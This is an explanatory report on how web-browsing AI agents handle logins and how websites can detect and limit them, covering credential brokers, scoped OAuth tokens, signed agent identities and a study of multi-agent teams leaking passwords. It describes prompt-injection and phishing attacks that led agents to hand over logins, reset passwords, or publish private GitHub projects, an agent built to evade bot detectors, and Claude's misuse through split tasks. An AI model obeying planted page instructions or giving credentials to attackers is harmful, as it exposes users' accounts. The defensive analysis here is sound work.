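hCaptcha sells tools that detect and control agents on websites, and its report ends by recommending them. In an article about the tests, Wolffarth (2025), in *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't*, who manages the firm's business with large customers, wrote that agent makers had "no meaningful safeguards in place". That is too strong even for hCaptcha's own results, since three of the five agents resisted some requests at first. But the firm's commercial interest can't explain away agents that reset other people's passwords on request.

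The tests are now more than a year old, and some products work differently. OpenAI's cloud browser gives the user control at the sign-in page, so it is poorly suited to trying a list of logins. But Operator was also supposed to give the user control at login, and Push got it to continue without doing so.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an Iranian user who asked Claude for help with malicious software and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. The spies in the 2025 campaign had also given Claude one harmless-looking piece at a time, while claiming to work for security companies.

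A single login looks harmless, so the AI developer is more likely to notice a pattern over time, such as one customer's agent signing in as hundreds of different people. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic eventually detected the attackers through their sustained activity and banned their accounts. It has since expanded its monitoring and updated the classifiers that detect high-risk users. These measures don't stop a criminal who runs an open model on their own computer, because the developer can't see the requests or cut off access.

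## Can an agent be given access without being given the password?

Yes, a developer can keep a password away from the model, and several products already do. Limiting what the agent does after logging in is harder, because a website normally gives anyone who logs in everything the account allows. The simplest safeguards need only a person at the keyboard. Giving the agent its own credential offers the strongest protection, but it works only if the website agrees to issue and check that credential.

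### A person types the password

In a human takeover, the agent stops at the login page and a person signs in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes how this worked in a product the company has since retired. The agent saw web pages through screenshots of a browser on a remote computer. At a login page, the user took control of that browser, and the software took no screenshots until the user handed control back. The browser kept its cookies, so the agent could use the account later.

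Its successor, ChatGPT Work, has the user type the password into a separate form. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, a second model first checks the sign-in request and its destination for signs of phishing. Earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI told users that its new cloud browser accepted no credentials and would stop at any page that required them. That restriction protected users' accounts, but it would have prevented the research office's agent from fetching subscription articles.

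A takeover keeps the password out of the model's context, so it can't end up in the agent's notes or in a prompt that an intruder reads. It doesn't limit what the agent does in the session that follows, and it takes up someone's time. MacStories' reviewer couldn't get the feature to work on a Mac, because some websites blocked the logins and at other times the screen froze or the login panel never appeared. The feature worked better on an iPhone, although one site made the reviewer solve several CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out).

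Because the sessions persist, someone in the office could sign in to 30 journals in the afternoon and let the agent work overnight. That would leave 30 accounts logged in with nobody watching them, and the agent would still stop at any journal whose session had expired.

### Approval prompts and lists of permitted websites

An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse a step before the agent takes it. By default, ChatGPT Work asks before it uses a website. The user can instead let it check each site's relevance and risk and approve the site itself, or allow every site, which OpenAI discourages. In June 2026, OpenAI described two precautions in its Atlas browser. The agent paused on certain financial sites to make sure the user was watching, and it could run in a logged-out mode that ignored existing cookies.

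A list of permitted websites would help even if the research office kept its spreadsheet. If the list included the journals and the supplier but not the former colleague's webmail, the software could refuse to open the webmail even though the agent had the password. The list would not stop the agent from ordering a centrifuge on the supplier's site.

A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that programmers had published for their agents. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of workaround. The test didn't cover websites, but a list of forbidden websites has a similar gap because it can't include an address that a fraudster has just registered.

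Prompts also work only if people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

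The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also promoting an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the decline within a session is hard to explain except by habit. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests people pay more attention to a few substantial requests than to many small ones. A request to log in to a named website may get more attention than a programming command, but the experiment didn't include logins.

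People also switch off permission prompts. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. If the office's agent asked permission at each of 30 journals, somebody would probably look for a similar setting.

### How a credential broker fills in the password

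1Password released its first credential broker for web agents on 8 October 2025. According to Wang, it worked with browsers run by Browserbase. The agent requested a login, the user approved the request, and 1Password sent the login over an encrypted channel to a copy of its extension in the remote browser. The company said in its Business Wire announcement that the software matched logins to the target website to prevent phishing.

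A version for Claude followed on 16 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). 1Password describes its steps in detail:

1. The user connects the two programs once. 1Password checks the digital signature on the Claude app to confirm that Anthropic published it, and the user approves the connection.
2. At a login page, the agent asks for a login, names the website and may add a reason. 1Password treats all of this as an unproven claim and uses it only to find logins saved for that website.
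3. The user sees the request in 1Password's own window, with the matching login already selected, and can approve it, choose another or refuse.
4. 1Password sends the approved login in encrypted form to its browser extension, which holds it in memory and never writes it to disk.
5. The extension compares the page's address with the one saved in the login. If they don't match, it fills in nothing.
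6. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. If it didn't, the extension erases the values before Claude looks again.
7. The extension tells Claude only whether the login worked. It discards its copy when the task ends or the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest.

The address check in step 5 still works if a fake login page fools the agent and a tired user approves the request without reading it. Few of Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command, so the check is a better safeguard than the user's approval.

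On 22 October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the method to other companies' products. Each agent proves its identity to 1Password with its own digital key. The user sees which login the agent needs and why, and approves the request on their own device. 1Password then fills in the form. The partners include Meta's Muse, Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and "dots", assistants that keep working between chats. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that dots could use saved logins from 2 December.

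A broker would be much better for the research office than the spreadsheet. The agent would see only the title, username and web address of a login that somebody had approved, and the other 39 logins would stay in the vault. 1Password also records each time it releases a login, so the office could check whether the agent had signed in to the supplier's portal on the day of the centrifuge order. If the office later wanted to keep the agent out, it could disconnect the agent from 1Password without changing a password that six people share.

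As of August 2026, according to 1Password, the Claude version worked only on a Mac, didn't support passkeys, and could fail on sites that use "Sign in with Google". It can fill in one-time codes, but the user has to store the secret that generates them in the same place as the password, much as the office did in its spreadsheet, although 1Password's vault is encrypted. Each new agent session needs a new approval. With the October product, how often the user must approve a login varies by agent, according to 1Password's FAQ.

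### After the login, the agent has the whole account

1Password's security guide lists four accepted risks in the design. An attacker who controls the user's computer can interfere with the protections. A compromised Claude app could send false requests, though the user would still have to approve them. The website and any scripts running on the page receive the password. After a successful login, the agent's own safeguards govern what it does.

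The last of these affects every user, including those with a secure computer. A colleague who approves a login so the agent can check a delivery date also lets it order a centrifuge in the same session, and 1Password won't prompt anyone to approve the order. Attacks that misuse a signed-in session, such as those Trail of Bits demonstrated, work just as well when a broker handled the login.

A website session can outlast the agent's access to the saved login. Anthropic says that access through 1Password ends when the task is complete, but the session lasts as long as the site and the browser allow. Xcelcor notes that a dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, and the user gives approval only at the start. The office should therefore have the agent log out or clear its cookies at the end of a task.

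Software between the agent and the website could limit the session instead. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a research system that controls a browser agent's network requests. An agent can't change anything on a website without sending the site a request, so a filter could allow requests that display orders and block the one that places an order. The supplier wouldn't need to change its portal.

But somebody would have to work out what each request does, and check the rules again whenever the supplier redesigned its site. Rashidi also found that every enforcement method in the survey relies on the person who writes the rules being honest, and that none deals with mistakes in the rules. If an office allowed the wrong request, even a strict filter would let it through.

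### Putting one agent in charge of the passwords

Letting one agent in a team handle all the logins resembles using a credential broker, except that a language model decides when to release the password. *From Monoliths to Swarms*, an August 2026 study from New York University Abu Dhabi, compared this arrangement with a single agent that did everything.

The team of AI agents had a dispatcher, five specialists for jobs such as shopping and social media, and a credential manager, the only agent with access to the passwords saved in the user's Chrome browser. The user, who had a saved Amazon login, asked the team to reply to an email and visit the product link in it. The link led to a page at ebuy.shop labeled "Amazon Sign In". In the attack the researchers describe, the shopping specialist treated the page as genuine and requested the Amazon login from the credential manager, which typed it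 into the form without checking the address.

The researchers ran the test 288 times with four models. The agents revealed both the username and the password in 241 runs, and only one of them in two other runs. Each percentage in the table comes from 36 runs.

| Model | Single agent gave up the login | Team gave up the login |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% |
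| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% |

Three of the models failed almost every time on their own, so dividing the work could hardly make them worse. GPT-5.4 gave up the login in four of 36 runs on its own, but in 25 of 36 when it worked as a team of agents. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers attribute it partly to each agent seeing only a fragment of the situation. By the time the request reached the credential manager, it looked like an ordinary request from a colleague for an Amazon password.

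Extra safety instructions reduced the GPT-5.4 team's failures from 92% to 58%. Making the agents plan before acting had the same effect on the team, but it raised the single agent's failures from none to 33%. In five runs, an agent noticed that the page's name didn't match its address, and in three of those it handed over the login anyway. These agents looked for an ebuy.shop login, found none, and tried the Amazon login instead.

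In a second attack, the checkout page showed an error, and a forum post recommended fixing it by uploading a file that contained the user's session data to an outside website. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell for this in 6% of runs as a single agent and 58% as a team. GPT-5.2 fell for it less often as a team (47%) than as a single agent (75%), but in many of the runs where the team avoided the attack, it did so by accident, because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed.

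All four models are now several months behind the best, and the user's instructions sent the agent to the fake page in every run, so these rates don't predict how often people will lose passwords. But the study shows that restricting passwords to one agent offers little protection if that agent releases them based on what another agent tells it. If a few lines of ordinary code had compared "amazon.com" with "ebuy.shop" before any password left the store, the first attack would have failed in all 288 runs.

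### A token that can only read orders

Limits on an agent's powers are reliable only if the website enforces them. The OAuth standard makes this possible. The account holder signs in on the website, sees what access the agent would get and approves it. The agent never receives the password. Instead, the website issues it a scoped token, a credential that permits only listed actions for a limited time.

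An ordinary OAuth token may not distinguish the agent from its user. An extension called token exchange addresses this. As Ganesan summarises it, the agent's software presents proof of identity for both the subject (the party it acts for) and the actor (the agent itself), and receives a new token that can identify both.

For the research office, a token for the supplier's portal might contain the following:

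```json
{
  "iss": "supplier-login-service",
  "aud": "supplier-portal",
  "sub": "research-office",
  "act": { "sub": "office-agent-1" },
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "orders", "actions": ["read_status"] }
  ],
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796637600,
  "jti": "token-0417",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-agent-key" }
}
```

The first two fields give the issuer and the intended recipient. A different supplier that received this token by mistake should reject it, because "aud" doesn't name that supplier.

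The "sub" field identifies whom the agent acts for. Here that is the whole office, because all six colleagues share one account with the supplier. If each colleague had an account, the field could identify the person who gave the agent its task. The "act" field identifies the agent, so the supplier's log would show whether the agent or a person had ordered the centrifuge, as long as the people logged in separately.

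The next field lists the permitted actions, in this case only reading the status of orders. If instructions on a hostile web page lead the agent to try to place an order, the portal will refuse the request. The issuer signs the token, so the agent can't add "place_order" to the list without invalidating the signature.

The two long numbers are times, counted in seconds since the start of 1970. The token starts at 9:00 on Monday 7 December 2026 (UTC) and expires an hour later. "jti" is a serial number, which the supplier can use to cancel this token without affecting anyone else's access. An hour may be longer than necessary. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that withdraws a permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of the task that required it.

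The last field ties the token to a cryptographic key that the agent's software holds. Many OAuth tokens lack this binding, so anyone who copies one can use it, as with a stolen session cookie. With the binding, a thief also needs the key.

A token can also be far too broad. Ganesan recounts a 2025 incident on GitHub in which someone planted instructions in a public project. An agent read them, opened its user's private projects and published their contents. The agent's single token covered every project the user could reach. A supplier that offers only "full access to your account" would give the office an equally broad token. Even with a narrow token, an agent can reveal anything it is allowed to read.

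Websites can also enforce limits without OAuth. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* describes an experimental website where users set each agent's limits. To identify an agent at login, the site shows it a random 32-digit number. The agent combines the number with a secret key and sends back the result, which proves that it has the key without revealing it.

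### Tracing a chain of delegation

Agents sometimes pass work to other agents, so a website's operator may want to know how the agent using the site got its authority. Nagabhushanaradhya proposes an extension to OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard built on OAuth. The extension adds fields for the agent's type, model and provider, and for the particular copy that is running. It also records who last delegated authority and, optionally, every earlier delegation.

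Each step records who gave permission, who received it, when, and for which actions, and can also include a purpose and further restrictions. For example, a colleague might allow the office's agent to read orders and download invoices, and the agent might delegate the invoice downloads to a helper. The supplier would check that the steps are in chronological order, that the agent that received permission in the first step is the one that delegated in the second, and that no step grants more permission than the one before it. A helper with permission to place orders would fail the last check.

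With these fields, a supplier could refuse a model with a known weakness, or admit only agents that received their authority directly from a person. But the proposal only recommends a cryptographic proof of the agent's origin and doesn't require one, so the supplier may have to trust the provider's claim about which model is running. The chain also shows the supplier who works with whom inside the office, and if the same identifiers appear on many websites, those sites could combine their records to track the agent. Nagabhushanaradhya is the sole author of the specification, which includes no trials.

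### A passkey for agents

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, is designed to give agents the security of a passkey without requiring the user to touch a device for every login. A separate program on the user's computer holds a different key for each website, in secure hardware where possible. The agent can use this program to sign in but can't read the keys.

The design uses the same defence against fake websites as passkeys. The software that runs the agent takes the website's address from the live network connection, not from the model. Even if the model mistakes ebuy.shop for Amazon, the authenticator has no key for ebuy.shop.

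The user sets the limits in a document called a mandate and signs it with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the agent's key, the websites it may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an end date. In the research office, a mandate might let the agent read orders at the supplier until Friday and require approval for each purchase.

When the agent checks a delivery, the supplier's portal sends a random challenge. The authenticator confirms that the mandate covers the action and signs a reply. The portal verifies the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key. If the agent tries to buy a centrifuge, the authenticator first sends a description of the purchase to a colleague's phone. The colleague's approval covers only that one purchase. The authenticator also keeps a signed record of every request it allows or refuses.

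Ganesan hasn't built the full system, so there are no figures on its speed, cost or ease of use. Ganesan evaluated the design on paper against five incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involved coding agents or programmers' credentials, and judges that it would have blocked three and contained the other two, including the GitHub leak, where a mandate would have limited the agent to named projects. This evidence is limited because Ganesan chose the incidents and drew the design's requirements from them, which made a good fit likely. None of the five involved an agent shopping or fetching articles on ordinary websites.

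Ganesan also lists several weaknesses. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so malicious software with administrator rights could impersonate the agent. An agent that obeys a hostile page can still misuse anything the mandate permits. Users may approve requests on their phones as automatically as Anthropic's testers did, although they would see fewer requests if only purchases needed approval.

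1Password has described a related design for agents on a user's own computer. The agent holds no long-lived key, and devices that a company doesn't manage get narrower permissions and more frequent checks.

### How the options compare

| Method | Does the model see the secret? | Can the agent's powers be limited? | Can one agent be cut off? | Must the website cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the agent's context | Yes | No | Only by changing the password | No |
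| Human takeover | No | No | Yes, by ending its session | No |
| Approval prompts and site lists | Depends on who enters the password | Only by the agent's own software | Only if the agent lacks the password | No |
| Credential broker | No | Which accounts, but not what it does in them | Yes, but existing sessions must be ended separately | No |
| OAuth scoped token | Never the password; the token only if the software exposes it | Yes, as finely as the website allows | Yes | Yes |
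| OpenID Connect for Agents | As for OAuth | Yes, at each step of delegation | Yes | Yes |
| Agent Authenticator (design only) | No | Yes, with approval for risky actions | Yes | Yes, for the full protection |

An office could combine these methods, for example by using a broker with a list of permitted sites and having the agent ask before spending money. But if a method works without the website's support, the website will still accept any action the session allows, so any limits depend on software that the user or the developer runs.

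### Why most websites still ask for a password

The website would bear much of the cost of a better system, while the benefits would go mainly to its customers and to the companies that sell agents. A supplier would have to divide access to its portal into separate permissions, issue tokens, check them on every request and give customers a page for cancelling them. Tokens usually work with an interface for programs, not with the pages people click through, so a small journal might have to build that interface first. The agents using it would then ignore the journal's advertisements. Amazon has even less reason to build such a system for Perplexity's agent, which it went to court to keep out.

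Payments are a partial exception, because card companies earn money when an agent buys something. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* mentions Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets agents pay with tokens but works only within Mastercard's network. In Europe, the second Payment Services Directive required banks to give registered firms access, even without a commercial motive.

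A website that did want to help agents would also have to choose a standard. Besides OpenID Connect for Agents and the Agent Authenticator, Ganesan lists four other proposals for identifying agents, most of them unfinished drafts. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has set up working groups on agents, and NIST has started a project. A small publisher could reasonably wait to see which proposal lasts. Researchers have paid little attention to the question so far, at least in work on coding agents, where only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey are mainly about identity and the delegation of credentials.

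Large companies are further ahead in giving agents access without passwords because they control both the login service and the applications. A company's central login service can already exchange an employee's login for a token to another business application, and Ganesan reports that providers of such services have adopted this method for agents. The method does little for someone who wants an agent to read a journal or pay an electricity bill.

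Brokers are spreading faster than tokens because they work with existing login pages. They may also slow the move to tokens, since a website has less reason to add token support if its customers' agents can already log in.

In the meantime, the research office could ask its supplier for a second user account that can view orders but not place them, a feature that many business portals offer for human staff. If a broker filled in that account's password, the agent's actions would appear under its own name in the supplier's log. The office could also close the account without affecting anyone else's access. Most journals and webmail services have no such feature, so an agent that logs in to them will still have full access to the account.

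## How can a website recognise and limit agents that log in?

Suppose the research office's supplier receives three logins, each with the right password. One comes from a customer's own agent, one from an agent that a customer's colleague runs on a shared account, and one from a thief's agent. The supplier presumably wants to keep out the thief and may be happy to serve the other two, but it can't tell them apart by the password.

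Other evidence helps mainly against the thief, whose agent usually logs in from a computer and network that the account has never used. If the thief is working through a leaked list, the supplier may also see hundreds of failed logins to other accounts. The colleague's agent is much harder to distinguish from the customer's, because both may run in the same kind of browser on the same office network, and the traffic doesn't show whether the account holder agreed. An agent running in a developer's cloud can also look like the thief's, because it logs in from an unfamiliar computer even when the customer sent it.

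### Checks at the login page

A rate limit caps the number of login attempts from one internet address, or on one account, in a given time. It works against a simple script that sends thousands of passwords from a few addresses. cside's *How AI Agents Break Account Security and How to Detect Bot-Driven ATO* (2026), from a company that sells protection against account takeover (ATO), warns that attackers now spread their attempts across many home internet connections. If a site allows five attempts per address per hour and the attacker has 10,000 addresses, a million attempts take 20 hours. Limiting attempts per account doesn't help much, because credential stuffing may try each account only once. The site can still notice an overall surge in failed logins. The office's agent would hit a rate limit only if it kept retrying an old password.

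A website can also check whether a password has leaked, for example by using the free service Have I Been Pwned. The site runs the password through a hash function, which always turns the same password into the same scrambled string, and sends the service the first five characters of that string. The service finds every leaked password whose hash starts with those characters and returns the rest of each hash. The site then looks for a match itself, so the service never receives the password or its full hash. If there is a match, the site can make the user prove their identity another way and choose a new password.

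NIST tells websites to check passwords against a list of common and leaked ones when users choose them. Checking again at each login also catches passwords that leak later. This targets credential stuffing, which depends on leaked passwords, but it misses passwords that criminals have stolen and not yet published. It could interrupt many honest people, since Cloudflare found leaked passwords in 41% of people's successful logins. A site can interrupt fewer of them by acting only when the username and password leaked together. The check would probably stop the office's agent from using the login from the public page, but not from using a journal login with a unique password.

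Device and location checks compare a visitor with the account's earlier visitors. A site can build a fingerprint from the visitor's internet address, the way the browser sets up an encrypted connection, and browser details such as screen size, fonts and number of processor cores. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six web agents, several older automation tools and human visitors to test websites, then trained software to identify each visitor. The software was right 60% of the time using only the internet address, 45% using only the encrypted connection, 93% using only browser details, and 99.3% using all three.

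A real website would probably do worse, because the human visits came from only two Linux machines and the software only had to recognise tools it had seen in training. Agents on the user's own computer also share the user's internet address, so an agent on a colleague's laptop may look much like the colleague. Cloud agents differ in the kinds of addresses they use. Data centres owned 88% of the addresses used by ChatGPT's agent, but only 1% to 2% of those used by the cloud versions of Skyvern and Browser Use, which send traffic through home connections.

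A device check is also useful after login. If a session cookie arrives from a different browser and network than those used to log in, someone may have stolen it. But a customer can cause a similar mismatch by copying cookies into an agent's browser or by switching networks on a train.

### Telling agents from people by their behaviour

Web agents click, type and scroll differently from people. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven agents and 56 students booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum on a test website. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, while the students' moved across the screen. Several agents pasted text or filled in a whole field at once. Manus typed, but left an average of only 1.4 milliseconds between keys.

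The researchers trained a classifier to identify each agent and to separate agents from people. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of its identifications that are right with the share of each kind of visitor it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.9994 using behaviour and 0.82 using only browser details. On a type of task it hadn't seen in training, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour, and between 0.93 and 0.97 using both kinds of evidence.

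Even then, the classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and an agent with a stored password can log in within seconds. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar delay. Its classifier identified six agents, human visitors and older crawlers perfectly from complete visits, but its F1 score was only just above 0.6 after three requests to the site. Behaviour is therefore more useful for deciding what a visitor may do after login than for deciding whether to let them in.

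Older detectors also lack a category for agents, so they classify every session as human or bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested four such detectors on sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three classified 30% to 39% of the sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their classifiers recognised every agent session in all 30 training runs. However, the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude did other tasks, so the classifiers may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart.

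Simple disguises don't always help an agent. Choudhary and colleagues also tested sessions that replayed recorded human mouse movements, and their classifiers still caught every one, because the automation software doesn't produce the raw signals that a physical mouse does. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents' stealth modes often made them easier to recognise. A more thorough disguise may work, though. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), detectors flagged none of 12 sessions by an agent designed to evade them. The sample is small, but detectors able to catch more than about 22% of such sessions would usually have flagged at least one. Detectors may therefore miss a determined criminal's agent even if they catch the ordinary ones that customers use.

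The same study reports a false-positive rate of 2.58%, meaning that the detectors mistook about one in 39 human sessions for an agent. Suppose a journal gets 100,000 sessions a day, 1,000 of them from agents. A detector that catches every agent would also flag about 2,550 of the 99,000 human sessions, so 72% of the flagged sessions would be human. Blocking every flagged session would therefore mostly block people, and the mistakes would matter much less if the journal asked for a code from the user's phone instead.

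### CAPTCHAs, second factors and passkeys

CAPTCHAs no longer reliably separate people from software. In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents on sites protected by defences that included the Prosopo CAPTCHA, Cloudflare's Turnstile (a mostly invisible check of the browser) and a proof-of-work system, which makes the visitor's computer solve a small calculation before the page loads. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed every defence. The other four passed the proof-of-work check, but Prosopo stopped most of them, including Browser Use, and ChatGPT's agent got stuck at Turnstile. Newer models may well pass more of these defences. Criminals can also pay people to solve the puzzles, so a CAPTCHA mostly makes each attempt more expensive.

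Requiring a one-time code as a second factor stops ordinary credential stuffing, because a list of leaked passwords doesn't include the codes. It also stops an agent that uses an office's shared password, unless the office has stored the secret that generates the codes with the password or someone is there to enter a code. If a website accepts only passkeys, passwords don't work at all, whether they come from a leaked list or the office's spreadsheet.

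Attackers can still get around the login page by using a stolen session cookie or resetting access through account recovery. cside calls recovery "the soft target" because it exists to admit people who have lost their usual proof of identity. If a site requires a passkey but lets anyone with access to the user's email replace it, the login is only as secure as the email account.

| Control | Would it stop the research office's agent? | Would it stop credential stuffing? |
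|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Rarely | Only if the attempts come from few addresses |
| Leaked-password check | Only where the password has leaked | Mostly, if the site's list is up to date |
| Device and location check | Rarely on a colleague's computer, more often in the cloud | Often, but attackers can imitate ordinary visitors |
| Behavioural detection | Often, but perhaps only after login | Often, but perhaps not agents built to evade it |
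| CAPTCHA | Some agents | Partly, by raising the cost |
| One-time code | Not if the agent has the secret | Yes, for the password alone |
| Passkey only | Yes, unless a person signs in first | Yes |

A site that mainly wants to stop thieves should start with leaked-password checks and second factors. These protect accounts from login attempts that rely only on a stolen password, whether made by a person, a script or an agent.

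### How an agent can identify itself

Legitimate agents could save websites much of this guesswork by identifying themselves. The simplest way is to give a name in the user-agent string, but anyone can copy that name, as criminals did in October's attack on an online marketplace. Many agents instead use Chrome's ordinary string, partly because websites display properly for Chrome.

Web Bot Auth replaces the copied name with a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. The process has five steps:

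1. The agent's developer creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs the name of the site it is visiting and the address of the public key. The signature also covers the times at which it starts and expires.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines, which contain the signature, a description of what it covers and the address of the key.
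4. The website fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
5. It checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are valid, the website knows that someone with the developer's private key signed the request, and it can apply its rules for that agent.

A criminal can copy the name "ChatGPT" but can't produce OpenAI's signature without OpenAI's private key. However, an attacker who captures a signed request may be able to reuse its signature on other pages of the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A developer can prevent some of this reuse by signing the page's address too. The basic signature also leaves out the contents of a submitted form, so it doesn't prove what the agent ordered. If someone steals the private key, the developer can remove the matching public key from its website, but other sites may accept signatures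 made with the stolen key until they refresh their saved copies of the public key.

Adoption is growing but incomplete. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025 and that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, adopted it as a working group draft in September 2026. CHEQ, a security vendor, lists OpenAI, Google and Shopify among the companies that sign requests. Shopify gives signed agents higher rate limits. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October, but at the end of that month the security company DataDome still saw only a "relatively small number" of signed requests from it.

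Other agents, including OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern, didn't sign their requests when Wang and colleagues studied them in the spring. A website therefore can't assume that an unsigned visitor is a person, or that an unsigned agent is hostile. A signature doesn't guarantee entry either. ChatGPT's agent signed its requests in Fayolle and colleagues' tests and still couldn't get past Turnstile.

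### A signature doesn't show who agreed

A valid signature from OpenAI would look the same whether the agent was acting for a customer, a colleague or a thief, because all three would be using OpenAI's product. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't show whether anyone authorised the request, and that their protocol doesn't authenticate human users. The signature also doesn't prove that an AI model made the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity.

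Websites also need to know which of a developer's users is behind a visit. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the website. If one person abuses a popular agent, a site that can identify only the developer must block all of the agent's users or none. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports a partial solution called a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. If the ID stays the same across visits, a site could also notice that one person's agent had logged in to 300 customers' accounts.

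Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes another proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that recognises a genuine customer issues an anonymous token, which the customer's agent can show to other sites. The token helps honest customers avoid CAPTCHAs, but it doesn't stop a genuine customer of one shop from logging in to a stranger's account at another.

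To learn whether the account holder agrees, a website has to ask them. The first time a signed agent uses an account, the site could send a message to a device it already trusts and ask whether to allow this agent and for how long. The research office would still have to decide which of its six colleagues should receive that message.

### Limits after login

A website can also limit risky actions without knowing whether a person or an agent is requesting them. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, recommends this because some agents will be indistinguishable from the customer. It suggests spending caps, a fresh confirmation before anything important, receipts, and a way to undo mistakes.

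A fresh confirmation would have prevented the office's unexplained centrifuge order. The supplier would have sent the colleague in charge of purchasing a message naming the item and price, and held the order until that person approved it. The supplier wouldn't have needed to know whether a colleague or the agent had placed the order. European banks already do something similar for many online payments. The customer approves a specific amount and recipient, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes.

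Password changes need at least as much protection, since whoever changes the password can lock out everyone else. Changing the email address or phone number is just as serious because the site sends its confirmations there, so the site should ask for approval through the old contact details before it accepts new ones. Confirmation doesn't help if the agent can read the mailbox that receives the code. A supplier shouldn't ask for approval to display a delivery date, because customers need to save their attention for requests such as approving an expensive order.

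Read-only access limits an agent more strictly. A website could let any visitor with a valid signature read orders but not place them, until the account holder allowed more. This would work only for agents that identify themselves, and developers would have a reason not to sign their agents if unsigned ones could do more. Shopify encourages signing by giving signed agents higher limits. Alternatively, a site could make every session read-only at first, including those of human customers, and ask for a second factor before the first change.

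Session expiry limits how long a stolen cookie works. NIST suggests that users log in again at least every 30 days for the least sensitive services, and every 24 hours at the next level of security. Shorter sessions do little to restrain an agent with a stored password, because it can log in again, but they interrupt an agent that needs a person to sign in. Okta also recommends being able to end a session quickly, which helps when the account holder sees an agent doing something wrong.

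A separate agent account, like the view-only one the office could request from its supplier, combines several of these limits. The website could link it to the customer's own account and give it a low spending cap. Scoped tokens can provide similar limits, but either method works only if customers use it instead of giving the agent their main password.

### The dispute over blocking agents

Websites have reason to be wary of agents because they bear much of the cost of fraud, and an agent that follows a hostile page's instructions can do damage from a customer's real account. Agents also affect how businesses earn money. In *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, Srinivasan (2026) asks what happens to companies built on the current web when agents bypass its rules. AEI's *The coming fight to define the agentic web* reports that Amazon has repeatedly changed the file that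 sets out where automated visitors may go, to keep out AI agents, and that eBay's user agreement now bans "buy-for-me agents".

Critics reply that security is a convenient reason to exclude competitors. TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* argues that AI shopping assistants could expose Amazon to much more competition from other retailers. According to Digiday, Amazon has kept outside AI companies at a distance while developing its own shopping chatbot, Rufus. Amazon has also tested a feature that buys things for customers from other companies' websites. That makes it harder for Amazon to argue that shopping agents are unacceptable in principle, although a shop may still reasonably object to how a particular agent behaves. Perplexity made the competition argument against Amazon in court.

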